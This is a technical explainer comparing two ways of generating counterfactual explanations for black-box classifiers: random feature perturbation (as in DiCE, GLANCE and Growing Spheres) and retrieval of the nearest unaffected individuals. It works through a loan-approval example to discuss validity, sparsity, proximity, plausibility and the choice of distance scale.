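# Counterfactual explanations from a black-box model: random feature changes versus nearest unaffected individuals

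## Counterfactual explanations and what a prediction-only interface allows

A counterfactual explanation identifies which of a person's details would have had to be different for an automated decision to go the other way. Lenders, recruiters and parole authorities use machine-learning models to sort people, and many of those models are too complicated to summarise in a sentence. A counterfactual explanation compares the person's record with a similar one that gets a better result from the model and reports the difference, so it doesn't need to describe how the model works.

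The current sense of "counterfactual explanation" goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a law-journal article about European data protection rules. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many different changes would usually produce another score, so the article borrows the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy, under which the ideal explanation alters the record as little as possible. Martens and Provost had earlier done something similar for text, removing words from web pages until a classifier stopped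 labelling them as adult content.

Most of the terms used here follow *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024). The model f takes a person's list of feature values, x, and returns 1 for the favourable outcome or 0 for the unfavourable one. People who get a 0 are called affected individuals, and those who get a 1 are called unaffected. An action is a set of changes to feature values, and applying it to x gives the counterfactual, x′. The explainer is the person or program that searches for x′. It may change features at random until the prediction flips (random perturbation), or it may look up the most similar real person who is unaffected (retrieval).

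### A small loan rule

Suppose a lender approves an application whenever

0.5 × income + 2 × years employed − 0.4 × debt ≥ 20,

with income and debt in thousands. The explainer cannot see this rule. The applicant has an income of 30, two years of employment and a debt of 20, which gives 15 + 4 − 8 = 11, nine points short. Incomes run from 20 to 100, years employed from 0 to 20 and debts from 0 to 50. To compare a raise with a longer employment record, divide each change by the range of its feature and add up the results.

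| Single change | New score | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 48 | 20 | 18/80 = 0.225 | approved |
| Years employed from 2 to 6.5 | 20 | 4.5/20 = 0.225 | approved |
| Debt from 20 to 0 | 19 | 20/50 = 0.4 | refused |

Two single changes tie for the smallest that works, each with a size of 0.225. Paying off the whole debt, probably the first change the applicant would think of, would leave the applicant one point short.

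No combination of changes has a distance below 0.225 either. Crossing the full range of income or years adds 40 points, while crossing the full range of debt adds only 20, so gaining nine points requires a distance of at least 9/40. Splitting the gain between income and years (39 thousand and 4.25 years, for example) gives the same distance as a single change. There are therefore infinitely many closest counterfactuals here, and distance alone gives no reason to prefer one. Clearing the debt and gaining the last point through a small raise gives a distance of 0.425.

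### A claim about the model

"With an income of 48 the lender would have approved" is a true statement about the rule, with years and debt held fixed. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast that the applicant will get the loan by earning 48, which may be false. Suppose the lender counts years with the current employer, and the applicant gets the raise by changing jobs. Years employed drop to zero, the score is 24 + 0 − 8 = 16, and the lender refuses again. After changing jobs, the applicant would have needed an income of 56.

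Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) describe much the same case in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name. Income rises because someone has changed position or gained experience, which may also show up in other features. They conclude that counterfactuals that ignore causal relations are in general unsuitable for recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better outcome in future.

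The difference is visible in the formulas that König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, set side by side. With c for the effort required, a counterfactual explanation solves

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = 1,

where x′ is simply another point in the table of possible records. Causal recourse solves

minimise c(x, a) subject to P(f(Xᵃ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

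where do(a) means that the person actually carries out action a, Xᵃ is the record after every knock-on effect has worked through, and t is the probability of success to aim for. To solve the causal version one needs a model of how the features influence each other. Querying f does not provide one, because f maps records to decisions and contains no information about what a new job does to anyone's years of employment.

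Even with a correct causal model, advice can stop working because people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a firm that screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected candidates could inflate that activity with tools that post changes automatically. If enough of them did, activity would no longer be a useful signal, and the firm's next model would give it little or no weight. Counterfactual explanations normally assume that the model stays the same. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) points out that the suggested changes are guaranteed to work only if the classifier is the same when the person reapplies.

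Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causality. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person, and that one important use of a counterfactual is to help people spot errors in their own data. The argument about errors seems right. If the lender has recorded an income of 30 for someone who earns 48, correcting the entry leaves every other field unchanged, so "all else equal" is the comparison that person needs, though it doesn't help someone who has to earn the extra money.

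*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which address why an application failed, from consequential recommendations, which set out what to do about it. Yet according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactual explanations have become almost the exclusive method of choice for recourse, although they often ignore links as obvious as the effect of income on savings. Random perturbation and retrieval both produce statements about f without using a causal model.

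### Four measures of quality

Validity is the minimum requirement, meaning that f(x′) = 1. For a group of n affected individuals, *FlowCF* (2026) computes validity as the number of valid counterfactuals divided by n. Verma and colleagues instead describe the denominator as the number of counterfactuals generated. The two definitions give different results when a method returns no counterfactual for some individuals. If a method finds valid counterfactuals for 60 of 100 people and returns nothing for the rest, its validity is 60% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

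Sparsity is the number of features that differ between x and x′, often written ‖x − x′‖₀. Lower is better, on the grounds that people find short explanations easier to follow. In the loan example, a raise alone has sparsity 1 and the mixture of raise and tenure has sparsity 2, so sparsity is one way to break the tie at 0.225.

Proximity is the distance d(x, x′), and here the choice of formula does a lot of work. For tables that mix numbers and categories a common choice is Gower's distance, which Dandl and colleagues use:

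d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σⱼ δⱼ,

where p is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δⱼ is |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| divided by the range of feature j. For a categorical one it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The result lies between 0 and 1. The loan example uses the sum and skips the division by p, so its 0.225 is a Gower distance of 0.075, and the ordering of candidates is the same. One consequence is easy to miss. Under this formula a change of occupation from sales to service costs as much as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest, so a search that minimises Gower distance will tend to leave categories alone.

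Wachter and colleagues proposed a different scale, the median absolute deviation (MAD). Take the median of a feature, measure how far each person lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. The distance is then

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ.

A change counts as small if the feature varies a lot among ordinary people. If the MAD were 10 thousand for income and 3 years for employment, the raise of 18 would add 1.8 to the distance and the extra 4.5 years would add 1.5, so the tie in the loan example would disappear. The MAD also resists outliers. One customer earning a million would stretch the income range from 80 to 980 and shrink the distance of the same raise from 0.225 to about 0.018, while the median would barely move. However, when more than half the records share a value, as with a feature that is zero for most people, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

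An experiment in the same article shows how much the scale matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. They then searched for the nearest record with an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average, because its values are small, and it proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With MAD weighting, the search left the grade-point averages unchanged and changed the exam scores instead, to 34.9 and 32.4.

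Proximity and cost are often reported as averages, which depend on who is included. *FlowCF* averages distance over the valid counterfactuals only, and Kavouras and colleagues average cost over the people whose prediction flips. Both choices are reasonable, but a method that fails on everyone far from approval will have a lower average distance and cost than one that succeeds with them. The average should therefore be reported with the success rate. For a set of actions applied to a group, Kavouras and colleagues call this rate effectiveness, the share of affected individuals whose prediction flips. Raising income by 18 flips the prediction for the applicant who scored 11 but only brings someone who scored 8 up to 17, which is not enough, so its effectiveness over the two of them is 50%.

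Plausibility concerns whether x′ looks like a record that a real person might have. Searching for the smallest change that flips a prediction is, as Wachter and colleagues note, essentially the search for an adversarial example, a barely visible edit that makes an image classifier go wrong. Such edits appear to work by stepping slightly outside the space of real images. Dandl and colleagues measure plausibility as a weighted average of the distances from x′ to its k nearest real records,

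Σᵢ wᵢ d(x′, x₍ᵢ₎), with weights that sum to 1,

where lower is better. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark, fits a density model to the data and reports the log-likelihood of x′, where higher is better. Either way someone has to hold real data, or a model fitted to it, before they can even say how plausible a counterfactual is.

These measures can conflict, so they don't combine into a single grade. The closest counterfactual tends to be right on the decision boundary, as an income of 48 is with a score of exactly 20, and it may resemble few real people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for choosing measures other than validity, and describes many of those measures as contradictory.

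### What the explainer holds

Verma and colleagues sort methods by the access they need: the model's complete internals, its gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input), or only its predictions. With black-box access, the last of these, the explainer submits a record, which counts as one query, and reads the result. Wachter and colleagues used gradients, despite titling their article "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box". They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired score, with the gradient-based optimiser ADAM, raising λ until the prediction came close enough to y′. The program that computed the explanation therefore needed more than predictions, although the person receiving it did not see inside the model.

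Some prediction-only interfaces return a score, and others return only a label. With scores, the explainer could work out the whole loan rule from four queries, one for the applicant's own record and one with each feature changed in turn, because the rule is linear. With labels, records that score 11 and 19.9 both come back as "refused". The explainer could still find the income threshold by checking that 100 thousand is enough and then repeatedly halving the interval, provided approval never reverses as income rises. Getting within a thousand would take seven more queries, for just one feature of a very simple model.

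Queries may also cost money. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes a bank that uses another company's model to decide on loans. The bank gets back only a yes or a no, and it either has a limited number of queries or must pay for them.

Querying the model can't provide some of the information needed, such as which features a counterfactual must leave unchanged. In the law-school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for the Black students changed their race to white. These counterfactuals are strong evidence that the prediction depended on race, but they are useless as advice. Verma and colleagues add an intermediate category for features such as a credit score, which can change but not through anyone's direct action. Someone who knows the domain has to decide which features belong in each category.

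Random perturbation also needs to be given the values each feature can take, which is a modest requirement. Without a range, the explainer might try an income of ten million, which the lender's rule would approve but which would teach the applicant nothing. Without a list of categories, it might submit words the model doesn't accept. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data*, part of the documentation for an open-source library, uses an age range of 17 to 90, working hours of 1 to 99, and lists of categories such as occupation and marital status. Its example is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma and a service job, for whom the model predicts a low income. A genetic search, which starts from random candidates and improves them, returns four valid counterfactuals. In three of them she is a widow with a postgraduate degree and a white-collar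 job, and in one of those three she works 97 hours a week. Each value is allowed, but the ranges and lists contain no information about which values go together.

Retrieving the nearest unaffected individuals requires a set of known records as well as query access to the model. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, defines an explainer as a function of the classifier, the person's record and a set of known instances. Query access can stand in for the classifier, but a prediction-only interface just labels the records submitted to it, so the known instances have to come from elsewhere. Owning the model and having these records are separate matters. The bank that Guerrero and Rojas describe doesn't own the model but presumably has files on its past applicants. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, works with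 the reverse case, in which the explainer can query the model and has feature constraints and summary statistics, but nobody is allowed to share the individual records. The DiCE software makes the same distinction between query access and records. Most of its methods need only each feature's minimum and maximum or its list of categories. If a user supplies only this information and selects the option that looks up neighbours, DiCE stops with an error, because that option needs the entire training data.

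## Changing features at random until the prediction flips

An explainer with query access and a list of permitted values for each feature can search for counterfactuals by trial and error. It copies the person's record, overwrites a feature with a random value, submits the copy and keeps it if the model returns the favourable outcome. If too few copies succeed, it changes more features. In outline:

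```
given: record x, model f, changeable features F,
       permitted values for each feature, distance d,
       batch size N, number of counterfactuals wanted K

make N copies of x and start an empty pool
for round 1, 2, ..., |F|:
    in each copy:
        choose a feature from F at random
        draw a permitted value and write it into the copy
    query f on all N copies
    add every copy with f = 1 to the pool
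    stop if the pool has at least K candidates
for each candidate in the pool:
    restore features to their values in x where f stays at 1
return the K candidates with the smallest d(x, candidate)
```

Changes accumulate, so a copy differs from x in at most one feature after the first round and at most two after the second. The last two steps take little compute and account for much of the counterfactual's closeness to the person, but widely used implementations leave out one or both of them.

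The crudest version in Guidotti's survey chooses both the features and their new values at random and returns any valid counterfactual it finds. It may change ten features where two would have been enough. But it avoids trying every combination of values on a grid, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 20 features and ten values for each, there are 200 single changes to try, 19,000 pairs and more than a million triples.

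### How close random draws get

The applicant in the loan example scores 11 where the lender requires 20, and the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.225. Suppose the explainer changes only the income, drawing uniformly between 20 and 100. Any draw of 48 or more flips the prediction, so the success rate is (100 − 48)/80 = 65%. The chance that 20 draws all fail is less than one in a billion.

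Getting a close counterfactual takes more draws than getting a valid one. If the explainer stops at its first success, the average income it proposes is 74, at a distance of 0.55, more than twice the optimum. If it makes 20 draws and returns the cheapest valid one, the result is much better. For that one to lie more than s above the optimum, all 20 draws must miss a stretch of width s, which has probability (1 − s)²⁰. The expected distance is therefore

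0.225 + ∫₀^0.65 (1 − s)²⁰ ds ≈ 0.225 + 1/21 ≈ 0.27,

or an income of just under 52. With n draws the excess is about 1/(n + 1), so 100 draws give 0.235 and 1,000 draws give 0.226.

These figures assume that income is already known to be worth changing. If each of the 20 draws changes one of the three features at random, about a third change debt, which cannot flip the prediction alone, and the expected distance of the closest successful candidate rises to about 0.30. Redrawing all three features at once succeeds 86% of the time, because the ranges cover many applicants far better off than this one, but the successful candidates are about 1.14 away on average, roughly five times the optimal distance. Starting with one feature and adding others in later rounds is a compromise between keeping explanations short and finding changes that only work together.

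Drawing incomes uniformly makes 95 as likely as 35. If the explainer has reference data, it could instead copy the income of a randomly chosen real applicant. If only a fifth of real applicants earn 48 or more, this cuts the success rate from 65% to 20%, but the successful values will probably be closer to 48, since higher incomes are usually rarer. Neither method takes the applicant's other features into account.

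### Undoing needless changes

A random candidate often contains changes that don't help flip the prediction, and some that make flipping it harder. For example, a copy with an income of 60, ten years of employment and a debt of 45 scores 30 + 20 − 18 = 32, so the lender approves it even though the debt has more than doubled.

The order in which the explainer undoes the changes affects the result. Restoring the income first gives 15 + 20 − 18 = 17, a refusal, so the income has to stay at 60 for now. Restoring the years instead gives 16, also a refusal. Restoring the debt works and raises the score to 42. The explainer can then restore the income too, for a score of 27, and the only remaining change is ten years of employment instead of two. A single pass through the features in this order would have kept the income change as well, and a procedure that stopped at the first refusal would have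 kept all three changes.

Restoring whole features improves sparsity. To improve proximity as well, the explainer has to shrink the remaining changes. For example, ten years is more than the applicant needs, and repeatedly halving the interval between two and ten would soon get close to 6.5.

### DiCE's random option

In the code, DiCE's random option first draws 1,000 complete random records, with numbers uniform over their permitted ranges and every category equally likely. It then makes 1,000 copies of the person's record. In each round, it picks one feature per copy and overwrites it with the value from the corresponding random record. The random records stay the same between rounds, so picking the same feature again doesn't change the copy. DiCE queries the model on all the copies, pools the valid ones and removes duplicates. It runs at least two rounds, even if the first produces enough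 counterfactuals. If the pool contains more than the user asked for, DiCE returns a random subset.

On the loan example, with all three features open to change, the first round would yield about 442 valid candidates with one change each, and the second would add about 472 with two. More than half the candidates would therefore change two features, although changing one is enough. Rounding increases that share because DiCE discards repeated candidates. If incomes are in whole thousands and employment in whole years, only 67 different single changes are valid (53 incomes and 14 lengths of employment), so about seven in eight of the remaining candidates would change two features.

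Choosing at random from this pool wastes most of the search. Some candidates are almost exactly at the optimal distance of 0.225, but the average single-change candidate is about 0.56 away. Sorting the pool by distance would need no further queries. A user can get much the same effect by requesting many counterfactuals and sorting them.

DiCE has a modest step for removing needless changes. An earlier version, in the source file *explainer base*, works only on numerical features. For each feature it sets a threshold, the smaller of the MAD and a low quantile (by default the tenth percentile) of people's distances from the median. If the candidate's change is below the threshold, DiCE moves the value back towards the original in steps of the feature's smallest unit until the prediction reverts, and keeps the last value that still flipped it. For features with a large range, DiCE can use a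 binary search instead.

The sparsity correction leaves larger changes as they are. With a MAD of 10 thousand for income, it would never alter a raise in the loan example, because every raise that works alone is at least 18 thousand. A proposed income of 90 would remain 90. The step can remove trivial differences but can't correct an overshoot. It also runs only when the user has supplied training data. When DiCE has just the ranges and categories, as in the documentation's example of the 22-year-old woman, the output includes a note that the correction is missing. This restriction seems avoidable, since restoring a feature and checking the prediction requires only queries to the model.

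The name "DiCE" covers several quite different methods, which makes the literature easy to misread. Microsoft's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML* presents the original framework, which uses determinantal point processes, a mathematical device for favouring sets whose members differ from one another. The random option has no such device. The introduction to the library's documentation misleadingly lists the random option among methods that sample points near the person while optimising a loss function, but the code samples across the full feature ranges and has no loss function. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* describes the option more accurately as "Independent random sampling of features".

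### GLANCE's Random Sampling and permutation importance

GLANCE searches for a few actions that work for many people, starting from a set of candidate actions. Kavouras and colleagues generated the candidates for their main experiments with DiCE's random option. They also wrote their own generator, Random Sampling, which likewise changes features at random until the prediction flips, but changes only the three features with the highest permutation importance. For a categorical feature, it draws only from the ten categories most frequent among unaffected individuals.

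Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It compares the model's accuracy on records with known outcomes before and after shuffling one column, so that each person gets someone else's value for that feature. The fall in accuracy, usually averaged over several shuffles, is the feature's importance. If shuffling the incomes lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%, income has an importance of 0.15. If shuffling the telephone column lowers it only to 84%, that feature has an importance of 0.01. Shuffling keeps the column's overall distribution but breaks its connection with the rest of each record.

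A good ranking of features can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a flip requires changes to three particular features out of 20, and a random value for each has a one in ten chance of being good enough. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features, so a search that picks three at random and gives them new random values succeeds about once in 1.1 million attempts. If the ranking identifies the right three, the search succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

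The restriction on categories probably matters less. In the German Credit data that Kavouras and colleagues use, 17 categorical features have a total of 68 categories, an average of four each, so a limit of ten will seldom exclude anything. The Adult census data has 97 categories across eight features, so the limit can exclude more.

Random Sampling relies on information about unaffected people, and on more of it than the description in the GLANCE paper suggests. In humancompatible.explain, the software package that includes GLANCE, the generator runs the model over the training data and selects everyone with a favourable prediction. From this group it takes the lowest and highest values of each numerical feature and the frequent categories. The importance calculation also needs a table of records with outcomes. An explainer with only query access and a list of ranges therefore couldn't run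 Random Sampling as written. After this preparation, though, the search uses only three feature names with their ranges or lists of categories, and never copies anyone's whole record. The package has no step for undoing changes, and like DiCE it returns a random subset of the valid candidates.

### Growing Spheres

A different approach is to search close to the person first and move outwards. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proposed an algorithm called Growing Spheres that does this without any data beyond the record itself. They wanted to minimise

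c(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + γ‖x − x′‖₀,

where the first term is the ordinary straight-line distance and the second is γ times the number of changed features. The second term jumps whenever a feature changes, which makes the sum hard to minimise with queries alone, so the algorithm deals with the two terms one after the other. (The weight γ ends up playing no part in either stage.)

With all features scaled to the same range, the algorithm draws n points from a ball of radius η around x. If the model classifies any of them favourably, the draws may have missed a closer boundary, so the algorithm halves η and draws again until none of the points is favourable. It then searches outwards through shells of thickness η, drawing each point by picking a random direction and a random distance from x between the shell's inner and outer radius. It stops at the first shell that contains a favourable point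 and takes the one nearest to x. In the second stage, it restores features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, and stops as soon as the prediction reverts.

On the loan example, the straight-line distance to the boundary is 9/√(40² + 40² + 20²) = 9/60 = 0.15. The search would end near an income of 38, four years of employment and a debt of 17.5, which changes all three features and scores 19 + 8 − 7 = 20. The second stage tries to restore the debt, the smallest change, but the score falls to 19, so it stops. The summed distance of 0.25 is close to the optimum of 0.225, and better than the 0.27 from 20 income draws, but the applicant is told to change three features when changing one would be enough. This happens because minimizing straight-line distance tends to spread a change over many features, and a point that has only just crossed the boundary crosses back if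 any of those changes is undone.

The second stage does better on models that split on one feature at a time, as decision trees do. Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. They drew 10,000 points per shell, with η at 0.001. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. For an article about the White House recruiting programmers, the explanation changed only two features, both related to the popularity of related articles.

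*Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) compared Growing Spheres with three other methods on two medical datasets with purely numerical features. Growing Spheres produced the closest counterfactuals for every model. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, it changed an average of 1.7 features for a decision tree, 7.4 for a random forest and 12.1 for a neural network. The paper concludes that the type of model has no significant effect on the counterfactuals, but its sparsity figures for Growing Spheres don't fit that conclusion well. The loan example suggests that the figures differ because the second stage can undo few of the changes when the boundary is smooth and slanted.

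The number of features also affects the first stage. In a high-dimensional space, almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. With 58 features and a flat boundary, a batch of 10,000 points contains on average less than one favourable point until the shell's radius is about twice the distance to the boundary. The second stage can remove nearly all of this excess distance if the boundary depends on a single feature, by restoring the other 57, but much of it will remain if the boundary depends on many features.

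Stopping at the first failed restoration can leave changes that are clearly unnecessary. For a refused applicant in the German Credit data, Guidotti ran a version of Growing Spheres that returns several counterfactuals. One added a co-applicant. Another added a co-applicant and made the applicant unemployed, although the first shows that the unemployment was unnecessary. Guidotti also found that running the method again on the same person could give different counterfactuals, as it could with the purely random explainer.

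### Where random search breaks down

Random changes flip the loan decision easily because most of the permitted income range leads to approval. If a fraction p of the possible draws is favourable, n draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 draws, that is 37%, so a search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove that none exists. The basic algorithm uses only the fact that a draw failed, so a copy that scores 19.9 has no more influence on the next draw than one that scores 5. Genetic search uses the scores when the interface returns them.

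Flips that need several changes together are even harder to find. In the earlier case, three features out of 20 must change, and each random value has a one in ten chance of being good enough. With DiCE's settings, the search runs for up to 20 rounds, and by the end about a quarter of the 1,000 copies will have changed all three necessary features. But each copy gets only one random value per feature, and the chance that all three are good enough is one in a thousand. The search therefore has about a 22% chance of finding a flip. A successful copy would typically have changed around 13 features, ten of them needlessly, so Guidotti's remark about changing ten features instead of two is not an exaggeration.

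Independent draws also combine values that can't occur together. Suppose the loan applicant is 24 and could not have started work before 16, which allows at most eight years of employment. Under the lender's rule, a uniform draw for years employed is valid anywhere from 6.5 to 20, so 12 of those 13.5 years, or 89% of the valid draws, are impossible for this applicant. These draws still count as valid because the rule doesn't compare employment with age. The explainer could add a constraint that links the two, but someone would have to think of it first, and a table with 20 columns may have many such links.

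Searching close to the person makes the changes smaller, but it doesn't ensure that they are possible. In the diabetes data, Moreira and colleagues found Growing Spheres changing a patient's age from 34 to 39 so that the patient would not have diabetes. Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they aimed to learn about the classifier, whether or not its behaviour makes sense. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) showed that models can also have small favourable regions that contain no real people. A random draw can land in one of these regions.

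Restricting the search to globally important features can also exclude the one that matters for a particular person, because the ranking describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment, whatever their score, and 2% of applicants have one. Shuffling that column changes the entry for only about 3.9% of people (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), so accuracy can't fall by more than 3.9 percentage points. Income, years employed and debt could easily all rank higher. For an applicant with a judgment, Random Sampling would then redraw those three features a thousand times per round without flipping the prediction, since only clearing the judgment could help. Correlated features can also distort the ranking. If two columns carry nearly the same information, shuffling either one alone may reduce accuracy only slightly, and both can drop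 out of the top three.

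## Retrieving the nearest unaffected individuals

An explainer that holds reference data doesn't have to invent records at all. It can run the model on the people already on file, set aside everyone who gets the favourable outcome, and look up which of them most resembles the person the model refused. In outline:

```
given: model f, reference data Z, distance d,
       number of counterfactuals wanted k

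once:
    query f on every record in Z
    store the records with f = 1 as U

for each affected person x:
    compute d(x, z) for every z in U
    return the k records with the smallest distance
```

Suppose the lender's files contain three unaffected people, A, B and C. As before, each difference counts as a fraction of the feature's range.

| Person | Income | Years employed | Debt | Score | Distance from applicant | Features that differ |
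|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 2 | 20 | 11 | – | – |
| A | 42 | 5 | 18 | 23.8 | 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.34 | 3 |
| B | 35 | 8 | 10 | 29.5 | 0.0625 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5625 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 25 | 24 | 0.375 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.475 | 2 |

With k = 1, the explainer returns A. The applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone with an income of 42, five years of employment and a debt of 18. However, A is about one and a half times as far away as the closest possible counterfactual, at 0.225, and differs in all three features, although changing one would be enough. The applicant doesn't need the lower debt, because with A's income and years of employment and the applicant's own debt, the score would still be 23.

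C owes more than the applicant, but the lender still approves C. An applicant shown C's record might wonder what the extra debt has to do with the explanation, when it is just a fact about C. A real record includes all of a person's feature values, helpful or not, so several later methods start from the neighbour and copy only some of its values.

### Nearest unlike neighbours and the What-If Tool

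Retrieval is older than the literature on counterfactual explanations. It comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves new problems by finding similar past cases and reusing their outcomes. The closest stored case with a different outcome is called the "nearest unlike neighbour". DEEL's *Naive CounterFactuals*, a documentation page for an explanation library, credits the concept to Belur Dasarathy in 1991. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to measure how much confidence a nearest-neighbour system's decision deserves, so that a user could set a threshold for accepting decisions. Work on retrieving cases as explanations followed in the early 2000s. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) cites several examples, including a system for decisions about treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection.

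According to *DisCERN* (2021), such neighbours should make good explanations because they tend to be close to the decision boundary, where few changes should be enough to flip the decision. How close they are depends on the number of records. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) sets a stricter standard, that a good counterfactual is an unlike neighbour that differs in at most two features, and checks whether 20 classic datasets contain enough such pairs. C meets this standard but A doesn't, although A is closer.

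*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program for examining models without writing much code. The user selects a person, and the program finds the most similar person with a different prediction. The distance between two people x and z is a sum over features, d(x, z) = Σⱼ δⱼ. For a numerical feature, δⱼ is |xⱼ − zⱼ| divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, δⱼ is 0 if the values match, and otherwise the probability that two random records share a value for that feature. Users can also combine the δⱼ as a straight-line distance.

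The distance uses an unusual rule for categories, in which a mismatch adds the probability that two random people would match. If everyone has one of ten equally common occupations, that probability is 0.1, so a different occupation adds only 0.1 to the distance. On a yes/no feature where 95% of people have the same value, a mismatch adds about 0.9. It seems sensible that differing on something nearly everyone shares counts for a lot, but no mismatch can count for more than one standard deviation of a numerical feature.

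Wexler and colleagues demonstrated the tool on 500 people from census data. They selected someone whom a neural network had placed in the low-income class. The nearest person in the high-income class was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains, while the selected person had gains of $3,411. It seems odd that having no gains would go with a higher predicted income, especially since raising the selected person's gains to $20,000 also flipped the prediction. A plot of the network's score against capital gains explained both results by showing that the network had learned to associate small gains, but not zero gains, with low incomes. The comparison with the neighbour suggested this pattern but couldn't establish it alone, because the two people also differed in age and hours.

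### GLANCE's Nearest Neighbors and DiCE's KD-tree

Kavouras and colleagues describe the Nearest Neighbors generator in the GLANCE framework much as outlined above. It stores all unaffected individuals in memory and returns the k nearest. The packaged version, humancompatible.explain, runs the model over the whole table and keeps the rows with a prediction of 1. It then converts each category into its own column of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding) and leaves numeric features unchanged. If a user requests more neighbours than there are unaffected people, it issues a warning and returns them all.

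The package also takes a list of features that may change, but the retrieval step does not use it, so the nearest neighbour may differ from the person in sex or race if the table includes them.

DiCE's equivalent uses a KD-tree, a data structure that repeatedly splits the records by one feature at a time so that a search can skip blocks of distant ones. This speeds up the search without changing which neighbours are nearest. DiCE also runs the model first and puts only records with the desired prediction into the tree. If there are none, it builds no tree. Unlike the GLANCE package, DiCE has a step to ensure that only the features the user has allowed to change will vary. According to DiCE's package documentation, the KD-tree option uses the sparsity weight but ignores the proximity weight, so raising the proximity weight to get closer counterfactuals has no effect.

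The KD-tree option did poorly in two papers' preliminary experiments. Kavouras and colleagues dropped it because its counterfactuals required too much change. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) chose DiCE's genetic search because it did substantially better than both the KD-tree and random options. Neither paper gives figures for these experiments, so it's hard to know how much of the problem comes from retrieval in general and how much from DiCE's distance function.

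### The choice of scale

The distance used to find the nearest individuals may be unreliable. Neither the function that builds DiCE's tree nor the GLANCE package's retrieval code scales the features. DiCE passes the encoded records to scikit-learn's *KDTree*, which uses straight-line distance by default. Unless the user has already rescaled the numbers, their units of measurement affect the result.

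In the loan example, with money in thousands of pounds, the straight-line distance is √(12² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 12.5 to A and √(5² + 6² + 10²) ≈ 12.7 to B, so A is slightly nearer. If the lender records money in pounds instead, the distances become about 12,166 and 11,180, and the explainer returns B because years of employment now add almost nothing to the distance.

Numeric features can also outweigh categorical ones. With one-hot encoding, a mismatch changes two columns by 1 each and adds 2 to the squared distance. The Adult census data has eight categorical features, so someone of the same age who differs on all eight is at a squared distance of 16, while someone who matches on all eight but is five years older is at 25. The search would rank the first person as nearer, despite their different education, occupation and marital status.

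Dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it does not determine how much a mismatch in a categorical feature should add to the distance. Suppose A has a different occupation from the applicant, while B and C have the same one. The sum used in the loan example adds 1 for the mismatch, which raises A's distance from 0.34 to 1.34 and makes C the nearest neighbour. Under the What-If Tool's distance, with standard deviations of 15 for income, 5 for years and 12 for debt, A is 1.57 away before occupation is included, and B and C are both about 2.4 away. If there were ten equally common occupations, the mismatch would add 0.1 to A's distance, and A would still be much nearer than B or C.

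Both distances are reasonable, but neither is the right one, because the data do not determine how large a rise in income is equivalent to a change of occupation. Dandl and colleagues let users of their version of the What-If method choose the distance. Someone producing an explanation could at least check whether the nearest neighbour stays the same under two or three plausible scales.

### When validity is guaranteed

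Every record in U has a favourable prediction, so any record the explainer returns is a valid counterfactual, even if it is far from the affected individual. This holds as long as U contains at least one record. Random perturbation offers no such guarantee, because it may fail to find a valid counterfactual no matter how many draws it makes.

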